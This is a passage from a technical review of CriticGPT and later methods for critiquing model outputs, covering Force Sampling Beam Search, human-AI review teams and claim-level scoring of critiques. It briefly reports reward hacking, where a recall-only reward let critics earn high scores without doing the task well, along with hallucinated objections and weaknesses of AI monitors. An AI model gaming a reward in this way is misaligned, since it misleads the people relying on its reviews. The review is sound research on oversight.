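| Comparison on natural bugs | Share preferring the first | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against human | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Human with CriticGPT against human | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

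These intervals are about half as wide as the usual 95% intervals, but all three results stay above 50% even when the intervals are doubled. Two different comparisons round to 63%, which is why the paper's abstract gives that figure for the win over human critiques, while OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives it for the win over ChatGPT.

To measure how much of the gain came from training, the team trained critics of several sizes, up to the size of GPT-4, and tested them without the search. At each size, the trained critic missed fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT. The researchers extended ChatGPT's curve to larger models and estimated that matching the trained critic without the new data would take about 30 times more pre-training compute. They called this extrapolation naive, since it goes well past the largest model they tested. The estimate also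 applies only to planted bugs, the type the critic had trained on.

### Second opinions on "flawless" answers

One experiment used mostly answers that did not involve programming. The researchers took a large set of answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless, and CriticGPT wrote one critique of each without the search. Where it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said CriticGPT had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

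The 24% is a share of only the answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% is a share of answers rated flawless in general. Suppose the critic flags 200 of 1,000 such answers. Reviewers would then downgrade 48 of them, whereas a second rating of all 1,000 would downgrade 60. So the result suggests that CriticGPT is good at picking out answers worth rechecking, but it does not establish that critiques uncover more flaws in total.

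Some reviewers may also have accepted false objections. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that contractors sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a hallucinated problem. Saunders and colleagues had checked for this with deliberately misleading summaries, but the experiment with answers rated flawless had no planted flaws. Reviewers did find more real problems and fewer hallucinated ones when they started with the answers whose critiques had the highest reward-model scores.

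### People working with the critic

To test teams of humans and CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues gave contractors a form already filled in with CriticGPT's comments. Contractors often left comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added new ones.

The teams wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, and caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did. They hallucinated less than CriticGPT but more than people working alone, and ChatGPT hallucinated most. CriticGPT could be set to write shorter, more cautious critiques, but at every setting it made more spurious claims than the teams did in equally comprehensive critiques. This is probably because the people on the teams deleted false comments.

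Raters' overall preferences show no similar benefit from human editing. On natural bugs, the teams beat unaided people 60.4% of the time, and CriticGPT alone did so 62.8% of the time. The intervals overlap, so the lower figure for teams is not evidence that people made the critiques worse.

Jain and colleagues cite CriticGPT as a case where the human-AI team did not outperform the AI alone. That is true for catching bugs, but the team also hallucinated less than the AI alone. For fact-checking, Jain and colleagues sent people only the sentences on which the AI was least confident. The AI alone judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, and a majority vote of human raters judged 80.6% correctly. When people handled the 280 least certain sentences and the AI handled the rest, accuracy rose to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when those people could also see the AI's search results and quoted evidence.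 Accuracy improved because people were better than the AI on those 280 sentences. CriticGPT's contractors had no comparable way of knowing which comments most needed their judgment.

People may also defer too readily to a model they consider competent. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right. In one experiment, some participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In another, participants researched GPT-4's long answers online, and some also received the model's guidance on checking them. Both groups became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. Neither experiment used written critiques, but a contractor who starts with a page of confident comments could be swayed in the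 same way.

### Planted bugs and the bugs that models make

Planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find than the natural bugs in ChatGPT's code, and some types of error were rarer among them. CriticGPT learned to leave out many of those rarer types. On natural bugs, CriticGPT without the search could be less comprehensive than plain ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues attributed this partly to a more cautious style and partly to less training compute.

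They therefore also trained a version of ChatGPT with about as much data and compute as CriticGPT. CriticGPT without the search had higher precision and recall on natural bugs than this fairer baseline. What it learned from planted bugs carried over to natural ones, even though it neglected some kinds of error.

Whether planted bugs are easier or harder to catch than natural ones depends on how they are planted. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, asked 12 models to judge Verilog hardware code. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 natural bugs but only 9 of 504 bugs that a program made by changing one operator. Mahmud suggests that such a change is easy to see, while a bug written by a language model sits inside code that was generated to look right. CriticGPT's contractors could test their bugs against a critic, so their bugs were harder to catch than natural ones.

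The share of planted bugs that a reviewer catches also doesn't measure how often it rejects correct code. Across the 114 designs in the main test, Mahmud found that the models rejected correct code 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. Some models flagged more than half of the correct designs. A model that rejects nearly everything will also reject most buggy code, sometimes for the wrong reason.

Critique-bug inclusion guards against that because it requires the critique to describe the bug. In Mahmud's audit, 94% of correct rejections identified the actual defect. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), which used planted bugs in software, 99.5% of 3,643 correct rejections did. When recent models correctly reject code, then, they usually name the right bug. Naming the flaw can be harder outside code. Recchia and colleagues asked experts to write flawed solutions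 to graduate-level science questions, and the best model identified the first error in 69% of them.

McAleese and colleagues proposed training models to plant bugs that are closer to the mistakes models naturally make. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a similar system, in which one agent earns rewards for inserting valid, difficult bugs and another tries to repair them. Failed repairs become new bugs, which resemble the mistakes programmers make while working. *BugPilot* (2025) collects bugs more simply, by having an agent add features to existing software and keeping the cases where it accidentally breaks the tests. These accidental bugs were more efficient training data than deliberate ones. Both systems train agents to repair code, though, and *BugPilot* detects bugs with test suites, which essays and reports do not have.

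### Short code and scattered errors

CriticGPT reviewed short programs. The tampered answers averaged about 400 tokens, 95% were no longer than 660, and none involved several files. OpenAI also noted that the work focused on errors a critic can point to in one place, whereas real mistakes can be spread across an answer. For instance, two sections of a long report may each be reasonable but contradict each other, and highlighting a single passage would not capture the problem.

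*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) gives a rough idea of how longer material affects reviewers. The researchers tested five models on 100 small code changes with planted bugs and 50 real bug fixes from public projects. The best model's F1 was 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real ones. The typical planted example was 5 lines long and the typical real one 117, so the effect of length can't be separated from that of bug type. The labels for the real bugs are also doubtful, because the researchers counted every passage that a fix changed as the location of a bug, and fixes often include reformatting and unrelated tidying. Bad labels may therefore explain much of the drop, though short examples clearly cannot substitute for long ones.

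### Choosing between solutions to hard problems

Most of the evidence for CriticGPT concerns how many bugs it finds and which critiques people prefer. In RLHF, however, raters have to choose the better of two answers. McAleese and colleagues assumed that finding more bugs would lead to better choices, and in turn to better models. An ideal test would be to train one model on ratings made with critiques and another on ratings made without them, but they considered this too expensive.

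They did test the first part of the assumption on programming competition problems, where a test suite can determine which solution is correct. Contractors saw one solution that passed the tests and one that failed, with a critique of each, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. The critiques did not help significantly.

The researchers suspected an imbalance in compute. The problems were so hard that they had to sample many solutions from ChatGPT to find correct ones, but the critic wrote only one critique per solution. The critic was also an early version, without the search. The final CriticGPT might have helped, but the team did not report testing it on these problems.

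*Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) found a similar weakness. Models often could not produce an input that made an incorrect competition solution fail, even when they were given a correct solution. Both tests used models that are now well out of date. McAleese and colleagues expected competition problems to become a useful test as critics improved, because people's accuracy fell sharply on the harder problems and a good critique could therefore help them a lot.

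## Force Sampling Beam Search compared with plain sampling

Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS) makes a critic write more comments than it otherwise would and uses a reward model to throw out the weaker attempts. FSBS let McAleese and colleagues adjust the balance between missed bugs and spurious comments without retraining the critic.

### Why plain samples fall short

In plain sampling, a critique ends when the critic produces its end token, and CriticGPT's critiques tended to be short. The contractors whose rankings trained its reward model were told to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques without nitpicks. Every extra comment risked adding a false claim, so making only a few safe comments was often a good strategy. That caution helps explain why CriticGPT, without the search, could cover less than ChatGPT on natural bugs.

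Models not trained as critics also stop listing flaws early, even when prompted to list them all. In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had a language model plant one to nine security flaws in files of 7,500 to 10,000 tokens, then asked five models to identify every flaw. In C files, Llama-3.3-70B found 94% of the flaws when there was one per file and 46% when there were nine. GPT-4o-mini fell from 90% to 30%. Almost everything that either model listed was correct, so the drop came from flaws they left out.

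That experiment probably overstates the problem somewhat, because the model that planted the flaws may not always have planted all nine. The pattern also varied by language. On Python files, Llama-3.3-70B's recall rose from 51% with one flaw to 59% with nine. All five models are also old now.

Asking a model for more comments also produces more false ones. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) added one sentence to a code reviewer's instructions, telling it to find what the visible tests do not cover. This raised the share of defective programs it flagged by 31 percentage points, but also raised the share of correct programs it flagged by 21 points. Having the model review the same work again can be worse still. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), the average number of correct findings per document fell from 1.4 with a single pass to 1.1 with a second, while incorrect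 findings rose from 4.2 to 4.4.

### How the search works

FSBS relies on the format of CriticGPT's highlights, which each begin with the quoted passage in a Markdown code block. Code blocks open with three backticks, so if a program adds three backticks to the end of an unfinished critique, the critic will almost certainly continue with a quotation and a comment on it. This is a form of constrained sampling, in which a program fixes some of the text and the model samples the rest.

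The search has three settings: n = 4 completions per attempt, k = 2 critiques kept after each round, and d = 4 rounds. It runs as follows:

1. Append the three backticks to an empty critique and sample four completions. Each one runs until the critic ends it, so it may contain several comments.
2. Score each completion with the reward model and keep the two with the highest scores.
3. Remove the end token from both, along with the last paragraph if it contains no highlight.
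4. Append three backticks to each of the two and sample four completions of each. This gives eight critiques, each with at least one more highlight than the critique it extends.
5. Score the eight, keep the best two, and continue in the same way until there have been four rounds of sampling.
6. Put the critiques from all four rounds into one list and choose the final critique from it.

The third step deals with the critic's habit of writing a conclusion. For example, CriticGPT's published critique of the `/safedir` function ends by saying that the issues "must be addressed for a more secure and robust implementation". Without the third step, the next forced comment would come after this line.

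The first round produces 4 critiques. Each later round extends 2 critiques in 4 ways, producing 8 more, for a total of 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28. In general, the total is n + (d − 1)kn, which McAleese and colleagues write as n[k(d − 1) + 1].

Critiques from the second round all have at least two highlights, those from the third at least three, and so on. Many have more, because one completion can add several comments. When the team ran the search with ChatGPT as the critic, critiques in one setting averaged seven highlights after four rounds.

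### How it differs from ordinary beam search

Ordinary beam search extends texts token by token and ranks them by probability. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version that uses a reward model only at the end, to select among the surviving texts. FSBS extends critiques by whole comments and uses the reward model after every round.

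The difference matters because a probable comment may not be useful. A critic could easily assign a higher probability to "this function has no documentation string" than to an explanation of why `/safedir_old` passes the path check, in which case ranking by probability would favour the nitpick.

Ranking by probability also distorts other searches that force a text to include particular words. *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* (2026) describes how one such method discards texts that use an improbable required word early and favours texts that leave the least probable word until last. FSBS requires the same three characters each time, so the critic has no difficult requirement to postpone. But the critic can satisfy the constraint by quoting any line of the program, so the constraint doesn't steer it towards difficult passages.

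FSBS resembles the verifier-guided searches used for mathematics, where a trained model scores partial solutions. In FSBS, the reward model scores finished critiques instead, which probably helps because it was trained on finished critiques.

The reward model scores each completion as a final critique, but the search should keep the one that would make the best start for a longer critique. Suppose one completion clearly describes a minor bug, while another is clumsy but would have identified the worst bug in its next comment. If the search keeps the first and drops the second, later rounds can't recover the second.

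### Choosing among the 28 critiques

The final choice is the critique with the highest value of

reward-model score + LENGTH_MODIFIER × number of highlights

The modifier is a number that the developer sets. Three invented candidates show its effect, with the winning total in bold:

| Candidate | Reward score | Highlights | Total at 0.1 | Total at 0.3 | Total at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.6 | 2 | **1.8** | 2.2 | 2.8 |
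| Medium | 1.2 | 4 | 1.6 | **2.4** | 3.6 |
| Long | 0.3 | 6 | 0.9 | 2.1 | **3.9** |

The short critique has the highest total score at any modifier below 0.2, the medium one between 0.2 and 0.45, and the long one above 0.45. At a modifier of 0.3, an extra comment raises the total if it lowers the reward score by less than 0.3.

With a high modifier, the formula can pick a critique that the reward model scores lower. The reward model scores the short critique 1.3 points above the long one, so if it is right, raters would prefer the short one about 79% of the time. With a modifier of 0.6, the formula still picks the long one. This can be sensible for a developer who cares more about missed bugs than raters do.

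The earlier rounds use only the reward score, not the modifier, to choose which critiques to keep. A developer can therefore run the search once and choose from the same 28 critiques at several modifier settings. But if the search drops an opening because it scored badly, a high modifier cannot recover the long critique that might have followed.

### How the critics compared

McAleese and colleagues tried four values of the modifier, chosen to match the 10th, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the critique lengths sampled during the search. They ran it with both CriticGPT and ChatGPT, using the reward model they had trained for critiques:

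| Length percentile | CriticGPT, average highlights | ChatGPT, average highlights |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2 | 4 |
| 25th | 3 | 5 |
| 50th | 4 | 6 |
| 75th | 5 | 7 |

CriticGPT's default was the 50th percentile.

Force Sampling Beam Search generally helped CriticGPT detect more planted bugs and write more comprehensive critiques of natural ones than it did with plain sampling. In a plot of comprehensiveness against the rate of spurious claims for natural bugs, CriticGPT without the search had high precision and lower recall. The search's four settings formed a trade-off curve, and raising the modifier made critiques more comprehensive but increased spurious claims.

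The search also made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but they were not highly precise at any setting, and they covered less of the trade-off between comprehensiveness and precision than CriticGPT's. A good scorer evidently could not make up for an untrained critic. If all 28 critiques contain a false claim, the one the search returns will too.

ChatGPT may have done worse partly because its critiques were longer, which the rating form's questions about nitpicks and fake problems penalized. At its shortest setting, ChatGPT averaged as many highlights as CriticGPT did at its default. The form had no questions about individual comments, so its results don't show what share of each critic's comments were false.

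The curve also does not show which setting would lead to the best-trained models. McAleese and colleagues lacked the resources to find out, because it would have taken a separate round of rating and training for each point on the curve.

### What a forced comment can cost

FSBS never returns an empty critique, because each of its 28 candidates begins with a highlight. This makes it a poor way to decide whether an answer has any flaws. OpenAI's team did not use FSBS when it rechecked answers that contractors had rated flawless.

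Forcing also causes trouble in flawed answers once the critic has covered the real problems. If a function has two bugs and the critic describes both in the first round, the search still adds at least three more highlights to the critiques it extends. The final choice can return to the first-round critique, but the length bonus makes this less likely. The bonus is the same for a fourth real bug as for a pointless remark, so only the reward model's score can separate the two. The modifier is also the same for every answer, although some answers have one flaw and others have ten.

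McAleese and colleagues did not measure how many false comments came from forcing. In a critique they published of a short encryption program, at least one of the two specific comments describes a hallucinated bug. It is unknown whether the critic would have made the same mistake without the search.

Some indirect evidence suggests that asking for more text leads to more false objections. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* compared reviewers that gave only a verdict with reviewers that also had to explain it and propose a fix. On labels corrected by adjudication, the longer task raised the rejection rate for correct programs from 3.7% to 5.9%, while the acceptance rate for buggy programs barely changed, from 1.0% to 0.8%. Unlike a critic that has just received an opening marker, these reviewers could still approve the code.

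Repetition is another risk. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) describes a similar technique for models that check mathematical solutions. When the checker finishes, a program adds a phrase such as "Did I miss something?" to make the checker continue, for up to four rounds in all. The phrase changes each time because the model repeated its previous round when the phrase stayed the same. FSBS adds the same marker in every round, and its formula counts a repeated comment as another highlight. The critic can see its earlier comments, which may discourage repetition, and the reward model may penalize any that remains.

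### The missing equal-compute baseline

Instead of sampling one critique, FSBS generates 28, uses a reward model to choose among them, forces extra comments, and adds a bonus for length. McAleese and colleagues report no comparison with best-of-28, in which the critic would write 28 independent critiques and the same formula would be used to choose one. Their results therefore show that FSBS as a whole beats a single plain sample, but not that the search itself contributes to the improvement.

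Plain sampling could also produce the trade-off curve, because independent critiques vary in length and a higher modifier would tend to pick longer ones from any batch. The curve might be narrower, though. If a cautious critic almost never writes five comments without forcing, 28 plain samples may not include a good critique of that length, and forcing would be the only quick way to get one.

A simplified calculation shows how a search could outperform plain sampling. Suppose each comment has a 30% chance of being correct and useful, regardless of the comments before it, and the goal is a critique with four such comments. One independent critique of four comments succeeds 0.3⁴ = 0.8% of the time, and at least one of 28 succeeds about 20% of the time. A search with the settings of FSBS succeeds about 50% of the time if it adds exactly one comment per round and its scorer always identifies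 good comments, because each round needs only one good comment among four or eight attempts.

In this example, the search also generates only 28 comments, while the independent critiques contain 112. If plain sampling were limited to 28 comments, it could produce only seven critiques, and the chance that at least one would succeed is less than 6%. Anyone comparing the two methods fairly therefore has to state what they hold equal. FSBS saves less text in practice than in the example because each completion runs to its natural end, but it still reuses the comments it has kept.

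He and colleagues prove a more general result. For long outputs, the guarantees for best-of-N can include a term that grows exponentially with length, while the corresponding term for their modified beam search grows polynomially. Their proof assumes that the beginning of the best output is always more probable than any rival beginning. If that assumption fails, a search that keeps only one text can discard the best output at least three-quarters of the time, no matter how many samples it draws. The theorem does not cover FSBS, which ranks by reward instead of probability, but FSBS needs a similar assumption that good critiques already score well when they are short.

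The example also assumed that the odds stay at 30% for every comment and that the reward model makes no errors. A response has a limited number of real flaws, so a fourth comment usually has worse odds than a first. A reward model's errors also matter more when it has many candidates to choose from. If 28 critiques are equally good and the reward model's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of half a point, the top critique will score about one point above average by chance.

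Best-of-28 has this problem too, but FSBS can make it worse. If the reward model overrates a false claim in the first round, the claim stays in every critique that builds on it. The human ratings are somewhat reassuring because contractors, not the reward model, judged the final critiques, and they found fewer hallucinated problems in CriticGPT's critiques than in ChatGPT's. But those contractors came from the same pool that supplied the reward model's training data, so they may well miss the same false claims that the reward model overrates.

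### What independent samples can do

Later studies show that repeated plain sampling can help a reviewer considerably. Dong had a model read 110 defective programs that had passed their visible tests, and counted a program as caught if any reading found a problem serious enough to block it. One reading caught 10.7% and eight caught 30.0%. Across the eight readings, the model also blocked 16.0% of a set of correct programs at least once. The eighth reading still added about 2 points of recall, so recall had not levelled off.

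If each reading had an independent 10.7% chance of catching each defect, eight readings would have caught about 60%. The actual figure was half that because the readings kept catching many of the same defects. Some of the rest may not be findable, since neither more samples nor a search can reliably find a flaw that depends on an unstated requirement. Three groups of models missed 57 defective programs in every reading. For 44 of them, two model raters judged that the written specification did not settle what the program should do.

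Repeated sampling also needs randomness. When Dong ran another model at temperature 0, it changed its verdict between readings on only 3 of the 110 programs, and its eighth reading added just 0.2 points. Dong notes that differences between the two models, apart from temperature, may account for some of this.

Combining samples can control the balance between recall and precision without a reward model. *PROBE* (2026) describes running a bug-finding agent several times and reporting only the findings that recur in at least n runs. Reporting every finding from five runs of Muse Spark 1.3 gave a recall of 26.7%. Reporting only the findings common to all ten runs of GPT-5.6 Luna gave a precision of 10.5%. Each figure beat the best single run. Precision is low partly because the test counts a finding as correct only if it matches a bug that maintainers had fixed, and other findings may still be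 real.

In *SWR-Bench* (2025), a test of automated code review, merging several independent reviews into one significantly improved defect detection. *DeepCritic* (2025) shows that a majority vote over eight critiques judged mathematical solutions better than a single critique did, for every model tested. Free-form comments have no common verdict to count, so a person or program has to decide which ones make the same point.

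None of these studies compares repeated sampling with a search, and as of December 2026 there appears to be no published comparison of the two for critiques at equal compute. A useful comparison would use the same trained critic throughout and include best-of-28 with and without the length bonus, as well as forced comments without reward-model selection. Without such a comparison, it is unclear how much of FSBS's benefit comes from the search.

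### Search with an imperfect scorer

Research on other tasks suggests that search may help at small budgets but be unreliable at large ones. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) compared beam search with best-of-N on reasoning problems, using a learned verifier for scoring. Beam search did clearly better with few samples, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it eventually did worse than best-of-N. The decline appeared on easier problems, where further search amplified meaningless features that the verifier had learned to reward. On harder problems, beam search stayed ahead.

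Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found a similar reversal when they measured how often at least one completed solution was correct. On school mathematics, one type of verifier-guided search led repeated sampling by more than 20 percentage points when each method completed one solution, but trailed by about 5 points when each completed 32. On competition mathematics, it trailed by nearly 30 points when each completed 32. The search did worse even though it also generated and discarded many partial solutions, which are not counted in the 32.

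To find out why, Yu and colleagues examined the problems that one of their searches failed to solve. In 77% to 89% of these failures, the model had produced a partial solution that could have led to the right answer, but the verifier had discarded every such path. Unlike in the 2024 results, the search fell further behind on harder problems. It also did worse on problems unlike those in the training data. A critic's search could have the same weakness on new kinds of text, since the reward model would have to score critiques unlike those it was trained on.

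However, their measure favours repeated sampling because a correct solution anywhere in the batch counts, whereas a person who wants one critique needs a way to select it. Best-of-28 would depend on the same imperfect reward model as FSBS, but only once, at the end. FSBS keeps just two critiques per round and scores 28 in all, so it may fall in the range where searches tend to do well, although budgets for such different tasks are not directly comparable.

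A more careful search might avoid some of these failures. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) prove that small errors in scoring partial texts can build up over a long output, and that beam search can fall short even when the scores are exact. They propose an algorithm that sometimes deletes its latest step and tries again. FSBS can backtrack only in a limited way. It can return a shorter critique from an earlier round, but it cannot extend one that it has dropped.

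*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the closest comparison for open-ended writing. Small models answered medical and scientific questions that have no single correct answer, and a judge guided them. Best-of-N beat a single answer in all 32 settings tested, with an average gain of 7.8 points for 4 samples and 17.2 points for 40.

Beam search was less dependable. On medical questions, it raised one model's score from 26.4 to as much as 52.3. On science questions, it lowered another model's score from 55.1 with a single answer to between 40.5 and 54.8. Larger searches did better in every case.

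Zhang and colleagues did not give the two methods equal compute, and their judge had grading criteria for each question, which the reward model in FSBS lacks. Their judge also had to predict how an unfinished answer would turn out. FSBS avoids that difficulty by scoring finished critiques, so its search may be more reliable than theirs.

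## 2024 to 2026: scoring a critique claim by claim

Contractors rated each of CriticGPT's critiques as a whole, but in 2024 other researchers began to split critiques into single claims and have a language model check each one. This lets them estimate precision and recall for critiques of summaries, essays and other outputs that have no answer key, but a person or a model first has to list the real problems.

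### Atomic claims

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, introduced MetaCritique, which scores a critique in three steps. GPT-4 does all the work:

1. It writes a reference answer to the question and a reference critique of the answer under review.
2. It splits the reference critique and the critique being scored into atomic information units, the smallest statements that make sense on their own.
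3. It labels the units. For precision, it uses the reference answer to decide whether each unit of the scored critique is true. For recall, it decides whether the scored critique covers each unit of the reference critique.

Suppose an answer claims that summer is warm because the Earth is closer to the Sun, and adds that the longest day of the year falls in June. A critique of this answer contains four units:

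| Unit of the critique | True? |
|---|---|
| Distance from the Sun does not cause the seasons | Yes |
| The tilt of the Earth's axis causes them | Yes |
| The Earth is closest to the Sun in July | No |
| The longest day falls in June only in the northern hemisphere | Yes |

The reference critique also has four:

| Unit of the reference critique | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Distance from the Sun does not cause the seasons | Yes |
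| The tilt of the Earth's axis causes them | Yes |
| The Earth is closest to the Sun in January | No |
| The answer should explain that summer sunlight is more direct | No |

Precision is 3/4, recall is 2/4, and F1 is 0.60. The point about the northern hemisphere raises precision but not recall, because the reference critique doesn't mention it. If GPT-4 had included that point in the reference critique, recall would be 3/5 and F1 would be 0.67.

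Sun and colleagues tested the method on 100 flawed answers to tasks such as question answering and summarization. GPT-4's labels for single units matched those of human annotators 85% to 89% of the time, about as often as another person's labels did. For critiques written by models, MetaCritique's F1 correlated at 0.89 with the F1 computed from the annotators' labels. When GPT-4 simply rated each critique from 1 to 7, the correlation was 0.39.

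However, the annotators labelled the same units as GPT-4 and used the same GPT-4 references, so the high correlation shows that GPT-4 can apply a reference critique, but not that the reference is complete. Two postgraduate students rated the quality of the references at about 6.5 out of 7, but they could have overlooked the same problems as GPT-4.

Human critiques had the highest precision in the test, at 83%, but their average F1 was 64%, below GPT-3.5's 69%, because their recall was lower. People wrote about 3 units per critique, while models wrote about 8 and the references contained about 7. People may have missed real problems, or they may have left out small ones that GPT-4 included in the references. Recall can't show which explanation is right when a model writes the reference, because it then measures how much of what that model listed also appears in the critique.

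Later tests also used reference critiques written by a model. *MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested critiques of answers to questions about images. GPT-4o wrote the reference critiques, given the correct or reference answers, and the researchers set each reference's score at 8 out of 10 to represent human level. GPT-4.1 then scored other models' critiques against these references. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 8.5, but GPT-4.1 tended to give longer critiques higher scores, so a score above 8 doesn't show that a critique is better than an expert's.

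### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

If the answer has a key, there is a cheaper way to score a critique: ask the critic whether the answer is correct, and check that verdict. But a critic can correctly reject a solution while blaming a step that contains no error. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, had people grade critiques from CriticBench, a test that scores critiques by their verdicts:

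| Share of all critiques | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality critique | 55.3% | 14.6% |
| Low-quality critique | 26.0% | 4.1% |

Nearly a third of the critiques that reached the right verdict were poor, and about a fifth of the good critiques reached the wrong verdict. Tang and colleagues instead score a critique by the revision it leads to.

The newer code reviewers described earlier nearly always named the actual defect when they correctly rejected a program, but "low quality" includes faults other than naming the wrong error.

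The problem is worse when a model compares two answers, since random guessing picks the better one half the time. Some reward models, called generative reward models, write a critique of both answers before choosing one. Training usually rewards them only for choosing the answer that people preferred. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Gemini 2.5 Pro's critique was flawed in 26% of the cases where the model chose correctly, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in 34%. On mathematics problems, where a lucky guess is unlikely, models rarely reached the right answer through invalid reasoning.

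In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this gap with checklists of human reasons. They started from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compare two answers and explain their preference. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate reasons and dropped generic ones, and the team kept examples with three to seven reasons. The model being tested lists its own reasons, for instance its top five, then chooses an answer.

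Another model scores how well each of these reasons matches each human reason, from 0 to 1. A program then finds the set of matches with the highest total score, using each reason at most once. Wang and colleagues divide this total by the number of human reasons and call the average over all examples rationale consistency. Because each reason can be matched only once, a vague complaint such as "A ignores the instructions" can't be counted as a match for three specific ones.

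In one example, a user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters and a message about playing in advance to relieve stress. The human checklist had four points: answer A left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the limit, and answer B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B, as the expert had. o3 gave three of the four reasons, and o3-mini gave none. Instead, o3-mini praised B's emoji and its heading, which said the advertisements were under 100 characters, without checking their lengths.

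Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. The rationale consistency of o3-mini was almost 50% lower than that of o3, although the two models chose the experts' preferred answer about equally often.

A score of 0.4 is hard to judge without knowing how much two experts' lists would overlap, and a model limited to five reasons can match at most five of seven. The comparison between models is more informative. Their ranking was similar on 207 creative-writing examples with reasons from different annotators (a rank correlation of 0.85).

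### Rewarding agreement with human critiques

A model may choose correctly despite writing a poor critique, so training can reward the quality of the critique as well as the choice. Three methods published in 2026 do this using the human explanations in HelpSteer3. All three give no reward to a critique that leads to the wrong choice, however good its reasons are.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, published in January, began by looking for a reliable way to grade critiques automatically. The researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand as sound or unsound. When they asked GPT-5 mini directly whether each critique was sound, it agreed with the labels 49% of the time. They then had it extract the core points of the model's critique and of a human's, leaving out nitpicks, and compute the F1 between them. This raised agreement to 86%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement rose from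 73% to 92%. The sample is tiny, but the large improvement suggests that models are much better at comparing a critique with a human one than at judging it unaided.

The reward depends on the choice and on this F1:

| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Invalid format | −1 |
| Wrong choice | 0 |
| Right choice, F1 of 0.5 or less | 1 |
| Right choice, F1 above 0.5 | 1 + λ |

The developer sets λ between 0 and 1. The researchers did not use recall alone because it tended to cause reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards without doing the task well.

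Most preference data has no human critiques, so the team trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the bonus. They had to keep updating it during training because its accuracy fell as the critic's writing changed. Giving the bonus only where a human critique existed worked worse than giving no bonus.

On seven tests of how well a reward model predicts preferences, the bonus raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 61.6% to 63.4%. The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%. The critiques also became less generic. The model trained with the bonus used words such as "incorrect" and "unrelated" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often, than the model trained only on choices.

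The team then used each reward model to train another language model. On average, four judges preferred the responses of the model trained with the bonus 52% of the time and those of the other model 39% of the time. The rest were ties.

Wang and colleagues, who published a month later, also reward the order of the reasons, using average precision. For each reason that matches the human checklist, they compute the share of reasons up to that point that match, then add these shares and divide by the length of the checklist. If the checklist has four items and the model's first and third reasons match, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If the third and fourth match instead, the score is (1/3 + 2/4) / 4 = 0.21. The final reward is this score if the model makes the right choice and 0 otherwise.

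Both factors turned out to be necessary. When the team rewarded only the reasons, the model's choices stopped following from its own reasoning. When they rewarded only the choice, the reasons got worse during training:

| | Before training | Choice only | Choice and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
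| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

The combined reward prevented the decline on creative writing but barely improved on the original model there. Much of what the model learned about giving reasons therefore didn't carry over to the new domain. The combined reward did help models choose correctly. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, a 30-billion-parameter model scored 82.0% with the combined reward and 75.7% with the reward for the choice alone. When the team used each reward model in RLHF to train another language model, that model's creative-writing score rose from 41.1% to 69.1% with the reward model trained on the combined reward and to 62.0% with the one trained on the choice alone.

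Both methods reduce a human critique to a single number. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, published in October, keep more of its content by turning it into a rubric. They train two helper models. One reads a question and two answers and writes a list of key points that a good critique should cover. It learns this from rubrics that a larger model derived from human critiques. The other labels each key point as matched, missing or incorrect, depending on whether the critique states it correctly, omits it or gets it wrong. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, the score is

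Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A wrong statement therefore lowers the score more than an omission. If the reference critique in the seasons example served as the rubric, two points would match, one would be missing and one would be incorrect, because the critique being scored says July instead of January. The score would be 4 / (4 + 1 + 2) = 0.57. A correct choice earns a reward of 1 plus a multiple of this score.

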